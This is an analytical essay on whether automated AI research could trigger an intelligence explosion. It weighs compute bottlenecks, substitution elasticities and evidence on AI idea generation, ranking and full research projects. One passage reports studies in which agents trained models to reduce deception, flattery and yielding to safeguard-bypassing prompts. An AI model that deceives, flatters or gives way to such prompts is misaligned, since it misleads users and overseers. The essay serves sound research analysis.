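AI can improve each factor by a different amount, and Oettl concludes that a bottleneck at any stage holds back the whole process. The formula doesn't quite support this. If AI makes design a thousand times as productive, the product of the factors also rises a thousandfold, however slow the tests are. One stage can set a limit only if the stages combine in some other way, such as one after another.

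### Stages in sequence

Suppose a project takes two years, one for questions, ideas and designs and one for testing. If AI did everything except the testing instantly, the project would still take a year, so the speed-up is at most twofold. In general, if testing takes a share s of the total time, the maximum speed-up is 1/s, or 1.25 times if testing takes 80 percent.

This limit applies to a single project with a fixed amount of testing. A laboratory with enough money and equipment could run many projects at once. Better designs could also reduce the number of tests. If the laboratory spends the year of testing trying five designs in turn and only the last works, an AI system that picked that design first would cut testing to a fifth of a year. The whole project would then be ten times as fast.

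### Physical tests

Drug development is much closer to the slow case. According to Oettl, clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. AI can now screen billions of candidate molecules, so the bottleneck has moved from design to trials. If the earlier stages took three years (a made-up figure) and the trials ten, making the earlier stages instant would shorten development from 13 years to ten.

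Chip design has a similar problem. AI can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months, but people still decide what the chip is for and what architecture it should have. A factory then has to make the chip and test its reliability.

In materials science, predictions can far outnumber tests. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, which Oettl gives as an example of what AI can do in design. A laboratory that made one a day would need about 6,000 years to finish. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000.

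Even the value of the predictions is disputed. GNoME estimates whether a crystal would be stable, which doesn't show that anyone can make it or would want to. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. GNoME therefore greatly increased the number of ideas to consider, but it is much less clear how many usable ones it added.

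### Digital tests

In software, testing is digital too, so AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without waiting for a factory or a hospital. AI research has this advantage, but its experiments use a lot of compute because researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training runs of its models.

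Adding AI researchers would leave each researcher with far less of this compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. If a company with 2,000 researchers added two million AI researchers but no new chips for experiments, each would have about a thousandth of the experiment compute that a researcher has now.

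AI researchers need compute to run, as well as for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless the total supply grows, using more compute to run AI researchers leaves less for their experiments.

Some experiments are also slow. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If each run depends on the results of the one before, a company can complete at most four a year, however many researchers it has. It could instead keep improving a model it has already trained, or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much either would help.

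### Substituting thought for compute

AI researchers with little compute for experiments could think harder about each one. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. (This σ is unrelated to the one in Tsur and Zemel's growth condition.) If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

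The standard formula combines experiment compute K and research labour L, including AI researchers, into a single measure of research effort:

effort = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ measures how important compute is. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). In the table, compute is fixed at 1, γ is one half, and only labour increases.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
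|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | almost 2 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The column for σ = 0.5 corresponds to the two-year project, where thinking time and testing time add up and the speed-up can't exceed a factor of two. Oettl's product has no such limit because its elasticity is 1.

Any σ below 1 gives a ceiling, but it may be very high. With the same equal weights, the ceiling is 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. So even if compute rules out endless acceleration, automated research could still become hundreds of times faster than today's.

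Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the research production function and let the number of AI researchers grow with the quality of the software. If φ is below 1, whether progress accelerates depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as it would without any limit on compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 after multiplying it by labour's weight, 1 − γ.
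- If σ is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, because research effort has a ceiling.

With φ above 1, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill suggest dividing r by three when the supply of experiment compute is fixed. The middle case requires the same division if labour's weight is one third.

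Even the middle case, in which labour's weight is one third, slows progress considerably. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if compute were never a bottleneck. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get an r of about 1.4, and assume that software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If labour's weight is one third, each doubling instead takes about 46 percent longer than the one before, and fewer than three happen in 17 months.

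### What companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and how much of it went to research. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

They did this in two ways. The first treats computing power itself as the input. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, assuming that bigger models require bigger experiments. The table gives the estimates of σ for the full data and for their checks.

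| Data or method | Computing power | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same companies' behaviour suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes by one method and almost perfect complements by the other.

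A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of computing power falls to a tenth, the largest training runs become 1,000 times as big, and companies use 1,000 times as much research compute per employee. Measured in computing power, σ is 3, because use rose a thousandfold when the price fell tenfold. But an experiment at the largest scale now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much, and companies still run the same number per employee. Measured in experiments, σ is zero, because companies haven't replaced the more expensive experiments with people.

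Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's compute went to experiments that year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two figures may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but it may not have stayed constant.

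The assumption weakens the second method most, because it makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company in every year. Relative prices can then explain only differences in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The first method has better data, but allowing for the size of training runs moves its estimate from 2.58 to about zero, when it should make no difference if computing power is the right input. The paper describes its findings as qualitatively similar in every check, but a different measure of compute prices gives 0.89, and a value below 1 would make compute and labour complements. When only the data from 2020 are used, the estimate is 1.49, with a margin of error that easily includes 1.

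Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute in AI research more easily than one input can replace another in the fields economists usually study. This is a reason to distrust estimates borrowed from those fields, but it doesn't show whether σ is above 1.

### Getting more from each experiment

Suppose frontier-scale experiments are what counts. Automated researchers could still look for ways to learn more from the compute they have.

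One way to ease the compute limit is to experiment on small models and extrapolate. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will work from a test at a thousandth of full scale, the same compute gives them a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolation from very small scales already works and that further research could improve it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate has no effect on whether progress keeps accelerating, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating for it to have an effect.

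Small tests can also mislead. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a laboratory that ran only small tests would have seen only a fraction of its value. But the speedrun improvements carried over well to a larger model. Extrapolating from small tests may therefore work well for small refinements and badly for the large ideas that have contributed most to progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case, in which the capability of an AI system is

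C = min(A, T) · T

Here A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. If real progress is even partly like this, a fixed supply of training compute would eventually stop it, however many experiments researchers could run. Past estimates of r would also be too high for a world with fixed compute, because they come from years when algorithms improved while compute grew.

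Automated researchers could also choose experiments better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that two of the most active speedrun contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If 20 ideas fail for every one that works, and every experiment uses the same amount of compute, perfect judgement would give about 21 times as many successes from the same compute, but only as a one-time gain.

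The third possibility is more efficient code. By METR's later count, 82 speedrun improvements made training 33 times as fast, so a contestant can now run 33 tests on that small model in the time one used to take. This helps as long as researchers keep testing at the same level of performance. But AI companies also use the gains to train better models, and then want to run experiments at that higher level. Whitfill and Wu argue that better algorithms improve experiments and final training runs in the same proportion, so a company that had enough compute for three frontier-scale experiments would still have enough for three.

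The number of frontier-scale experiments may even fall while companies are still expanding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research received a constant share of those chips and the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year, the number of these experiments would fall by about 27 percent a year, or almost four fifths over five years.

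Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the available data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way.

### How strong the feedback is

The threshold of 15 percent in the previous section comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu. They multiply the strengths of the three links in the feedback loop. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

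return to research × effect of capability on effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, because increasing training compute about 2.7-fold adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per index point.

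Their estimate that it is now about 9 percent per point is generous. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since the launch of its coding agent in February 2025. Since 1.09^16 is about 4, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point. But the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures people's productivity, whereas research effort includes experiments, which don't become more plentiful when people work faster.

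The paper also calculates the middle term in a way that shows directly how much compute matters. It multiplies the value of an extra index point, expressed as an equivalent increase in the number of AI researchers, by the share of research spending that pays for running them. It puts this value at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company must spend just over half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. No company has published this share. If labour and experiments are complements, the share would also tend to fall as AI researchers became cheaper, because the company would spend more of its budget on the experiments they need.

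This calculation leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill and treats better choices as equivalent to more compute. More capable AI then supplies more labour and also gets more out of experiments, so how a company divides its spending hardly matters. Progress sustains itself if the value of an index point is above about 0.21, as it is in three fifths of the range from 0.15 to 0.3. This is the best quantitative case that compute won't stop the loop, but it depends on full automation of AI research and on taste improving as fast in real frontier research as on the test.

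Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two requirements. AI systems have to take over research tasks quickly enough, and they have to become cheaper to run on the tasks they already do. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The second condition, efficiency, is usually the weaker, with a returns parameter of 1.07 and a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

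That result doesn't cover experiments, because the model deliberately leaves out the compute for experiments and training. Dividing by three again would reduce the estimate for efficiency to 0.36 and the top of its range to 0.84. Progress would then slow down in almost every simulation. The correction is rough, and it doesn't account for AI researchers finding ways to use experiments more efficiently. But it shows that an even chance of acceleration depends on having enough compute for experiments.

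In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe their calibration as very loose. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right, since the best direct evidence on σ is mixed. But the estimates of r above 1 for AI software shouldn't count as forecasts of acceleration unless there is reason to think experiments can keep up.

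Companies can also buy more compute. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, much as income from ideas pays for the next round of tests in Weitzman's model. This loop is slower than the software loop because better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If σ is close to zero, automated research could grow only about as fast as the supply of experiments, even with millions of AI researchers.

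## How AI research systems generate, sort and test ideas

When experiments are scarce, an automated researcher's value depends on which ideas it chooses to test. Language models can quickly write thousands of research ideas, but this helps little if most repeat each other or if nobody can tell which are worth an experiment. Researchers have measured both problems, and some have let AI systems carry out whole projects. Many of the most impressive results come from the companies that build these systems, and outsiders have run far fewer tests.

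### Generating ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, all about better ways to prompt language models. Each request included ten related papers, the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat those ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the number of distinct ideas stopped rising.

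In a blind comparison, reviewers gave the best AI ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and ideas from 49 human experts 4.8. The experts may not have offered their best work, since most came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it only slightly above the middle of their past ideas.

The figure of 200 depends on how software compares texts. The software converts each idea into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning identical. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Each new idea is compared with every earlier one, so the chance of a false match rises as the list grows. Suppose the software has a 1 percent chance of wrongly matching a new idea with any one earlier idea. After 100 ideas, it would wrongly reject 63 percent of new ideas, and after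 400, about 98 percent. Si and colleagues chose the threshold by reading sample pairs, but even a small error rate can add up over thousands of comparisons. The model certainly repeated itself a great deal, but it may have produced more than 200 distinct ideas.

Using several models might add variety to the ideas, unless the models all produce similar ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was almost as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

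These numbers are less striking beside a fairer comparison. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, though they say this only indicates the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them were above 0.8. Pairs of the models' answers still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests, so it's unclear whether people's answers would be more varied.

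Newer models repeat themselves about as much. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for metaphors on 12 subjects, and the average similarity between metaphors from the same model was again about 0.8. Four fifths of the metaphors for time involved a river. Different instructions changed the wording more than the ideas. With a prompt to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety more than tripled and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

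This evidence is indirect, because writing metaphors and mottos is very different from doing research. But Si and colleagues gave the model different papers to draw on to encourage variety, and it still ran out of new ideas. Such repetition would lower λ if many copies of one model did the research.

### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. An AI model identified the 311,000 papers that used AI, and its classifications agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

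Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues used embeddings to place papers in a space where similar papers are close together, then measured the width of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median width was 4.6 percent smaller for AI papers than for others, and AI papers covered a narrower region in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. The best explanation they found was that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful.

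A 4.6 percent difference is small, and since only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI, it doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.6 percent fewer topics. The measure also compares samples, so if AI lets scientists write three times as many papers, they could cover more topics in total even though each sample is narrower. The productivity figures may partly reflect more productive scientists adopting AI sooner. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but this can't rule out every other difference between them.

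*Bridging Distant Ideas* predicted that more productive AI would lead companies to combine more distant fields. The data from Hao and colleagues suggest the opposite, and *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may help scientists search near what they already know but make it harder to search further afield. However, most of the AI in these papers was conventional machine learning, which needs a large dataset on one problem. Language models may have a different effect because they draw on text from every field. Early data on their effect look similar but cover only a few years.

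### Sorting ideas

In the model of ranked tests, better predictions let a laboratory start with the candidates most likely to work. Si and colleagues tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could make such predictions. Given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it picked the accepted one 71 percent of the time. On ideas that nobody had carried out, its rankings matched those of expert reviewers only 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. But the reviewers matched each other only 56 percent of the time, so their opinions were a poor standard.

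Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead used experimental results as the standard in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which method in each pair had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a method published after the model's training data ended.

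| Test | System | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 published pairs | 77% | not tested |
| 45 published pairs on language models | 64.4% | 48.9% by majority vote |
| 33 pairs with an unpublished idea | 63.6% | not tested |

Five experts voted on each of the 45 pairs, after about nine minutes' thought each. They were right on 22 pairs, no better than guessing, while the system was right on 29. If Wen and colleagues had used only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, the experts would have been right on 27. So the sample is too small to show that the system beats a very good expert.

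For each of the 33 unpublished pairs, the system had to predict whether a new idea would beat an existing method. These pairs are the closest to real use, because nobody could have seen the results. The system was right on 21 of them, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The published pairs also often compare a paper's own method with older ones, but the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won, so it wasn't simply picking the newer one.

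Models without the special training scored about 50 percent, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they asked about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that always chose the first idea would have scored zero. These models may therefore have had some ability to identify which ideas work, though they couldn't do so reliably.

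Suppose a laboratory can run only one experiment and uses a system with this accuracy to choose which idea to test. The table shows how far above average the system's first choice would be, in standard deviations, assuming that the quality of ideas and the system's errors both follow normal distributions.

| Accuracy on pairs | 200 distinct ideas | 4,000 distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
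| 64% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 77% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 3.6 |

With 200 ideas, raising accuracy from 64 to 77 percent improves the first choice by 0.9 standard deviations. Twenty times as many ideas, at the lower accuracy, would improve it by less than 0.4. If these assumptions are roughly right, repetition costs a laboratory less than poor sorting does. (With a thicker tail, a larger pool would be worth more.)

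Later work suggests that sorting can improve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that specially trained small models match or beat leading models at this task, though it doesn't establish how much they would help a researcher choose ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and four universities, uses predictions to choose which experiments to run. It draws on more than 2,600 records of past experiments, which took over 171,000 hours on advanced AI chips. With the number of selections fixed, knowledge from earlier experiments on the same system increased the best improvement found by 15.8 percent, and knowledge from other systems increased it by 11.6 percent. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

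Past experiments, including failed ones, therefore seem to improve later choices. But a laboratory has to run many experiments before it can sort ideas well, and each record takes about 66 chip-hours to produce.

### Carrying out the ideas

The 33 unpublished pairs came from an experiment reported in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from the 2024 project, 24 from the AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers couldn't change the central method of their idea. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

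| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but lost that lead afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up below the human ideas, but that difference could be due to chance when each idea counts once. The researchers with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for those with human ideas. This might explain a little of the fall, although reviewers rated the code quality the same.

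Scores before execution also mostly predicted scores afterwards poorly, which fits the study by Wen and colleagues, where experts failed to predict results. An idea that reviewers find exciting may be no more likely to work than one they find dull, so high ratings for AI ideas are weak evidence that AI will produce more usable ones.

The study also shows that testing an idea can cost much more than generating it. Each project cost about $2,700 in pay ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus), before computing and reviews, and took weeks of a person's time. AI systems that can do this work would remove much of the cost. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and today's models might generate better ones.

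### When a program can score the result

AI systems have done best where a program can score every attempt. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is close to an automatic version of Weitzman's plant breeding. A language model proposes changes to programs, another program tests the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system doesn't need to predict which changes will work, because it can test so many. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve has found faster methods of multiplying matrices, and that one of its improvements shortened the training of Gemini models by 1 percent.

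That improvement shows part of the feedback loop, since an AI system made AI systems cheaper to train. But the gain was only 1 percent, and people chose the problem and wrote the test. The method also works only where a test is quick and the score measures what people want.

The NanoGPT speedrun meets both conditions. In 2025, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark turned the speedrun's early records into 19 tasks. In each task, an AI agent gets the code for one record and must match the next. Agents struggled even when they were given a detailed description of the improvement, so implementing a known idea was difficult, not just finding one.

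A year later, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline in a large automated search over ways of running the same training. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list this among several recent cases where agents beat people at improving a fixed score. The two tests differ, and the later result is the company's own claim, but together the results suggest that agents have become much better at this kind of engineering.

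Anthropic makes a similar claim about research on AI safety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, and they report that the agents outperformed human researchers. A program could score each attempt by how well the strong model performed. Kirgis and colleagues note that the comparison with people was limited.

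In August 2026, a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents propose training methods and data, try them and measure the results on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

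An agent that tries many methods can end up with one that suits its benchmarks only by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over, which is good evidence that the methods work beyond a single test. But Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The paper's title also includes an important qualifier, "well-characterized", that is missing from the title of the team's longer report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

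Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This may be true for these problems, but people had already chosen the misbehaviour to reduce and the benchmarks to measure it with. An agent can also try many bad ideas when tests are reliable and take little work, so a good first idea matters less than it would in a field where each test takes 103 hours of work.

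### Whole research projects

Much research has no fixed score to improve. A researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, judge whether an experiment was fair and know when to start again. Developers have tested whether AI can do such work by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but they can submit many and announce only those that are accepted. One AI-written paper passed peer review at a workshop. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers started from 256 candidates and submitted three chosen by hand, of which only that one was accepted.

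Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. The questions were about controlling the personas that language models adopt and detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access.

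The agents did almost all the engineering by themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis and his team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors at this stage. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

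The problems arose between the first ideas and the final papers. The agent working on data had six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for a new approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of this kind. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

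The agents spent too little on each idea to learn whether it was any good, even though they finished with more than half their model budget unused. More money or computing power would probably not have helped them much, because they were limited by their judgement about how to use the resources they had.

AI reviewers didn't solve the problem. They noticed many of the weaknesses that the human experts later criticized, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. This doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical correctness and too little to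 novelty, which would make them poor guides to what to try next.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent its budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left to develop the best one. Its one real improvement was finding data from the real world, but its paper had many of the same faults. The team plans to test newer models, and these results could soon be out of date.

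This is the most informative independent test, but it doesn't contradict the companies' claims, because agents can be very good at improving a score and still fail at research that has no score. It isn't known how much of AI companies' work is of each kind. If most progress comes from improving fixed measures, as in the speedrun, today's agents could speed it up a great deal even if they never write a good paper.

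### Checking what AI finds

Mathematics doesn't require a laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If checking becomes the bottleneck even in mathematics, other fields will probably find it harder to check their results.

OpenAI's results show how quickly the supply of proofs has grown. In February 2026 it tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such answers are correct without expert review. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding these results would cost about $2,000 at its usual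 prices, or $200 each. The estimate excludes the work of the people who then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with formal proofs in Lean. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript (a made-up figure), one person would need about 14 years to check them all. The release is too recent for outsiders to have checked it thoroughly, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model attempted.

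Formal proofs reduce this work considerably. Once a proof is written in Lean, a computer can confirm every step, and it can check 700 proofs as easily as seven. The model can also write the Lean version itself, as OpenAI says it did for the August results. Checking for correctness, at least, can therefore increase as models find more proofs.

But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript, because Lean would accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Lean also doesn't assess whether a result is interesting or new. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. A computer could have verified those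 proofs, but they would have added no new ideas to the stock.
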